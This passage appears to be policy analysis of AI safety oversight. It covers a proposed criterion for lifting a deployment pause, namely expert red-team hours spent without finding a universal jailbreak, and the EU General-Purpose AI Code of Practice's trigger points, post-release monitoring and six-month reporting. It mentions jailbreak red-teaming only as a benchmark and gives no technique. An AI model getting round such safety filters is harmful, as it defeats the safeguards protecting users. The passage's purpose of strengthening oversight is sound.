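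Outsiders can judge a pause like this more easily if the developer says in advance what result would end it. For example, the developer could require that three expert teams each work for 100 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Otherwise, commercial pressure may influence the developer's decision about when the filters are good enough.

In Europe, developers have also made commitments about what happens after release. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, asks developers to assess risks throughout a model's life, with lighter tests at trigger points that they define themselves, such as a change in the tools a model can use. It also asks them to monitor the model after release and suggests methods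 such as bug bounties and user feedback. Developers should also give independent evaluators free access to the model, including to versions with the fewest safeguards.

Developers are generally expected to send the EU's AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. OpenAI released three flagship models between July and November 2026, so a report on that schedule could miss an entire model. The trigger points matter more than the schedule, and the code largely lets each developer choose them.
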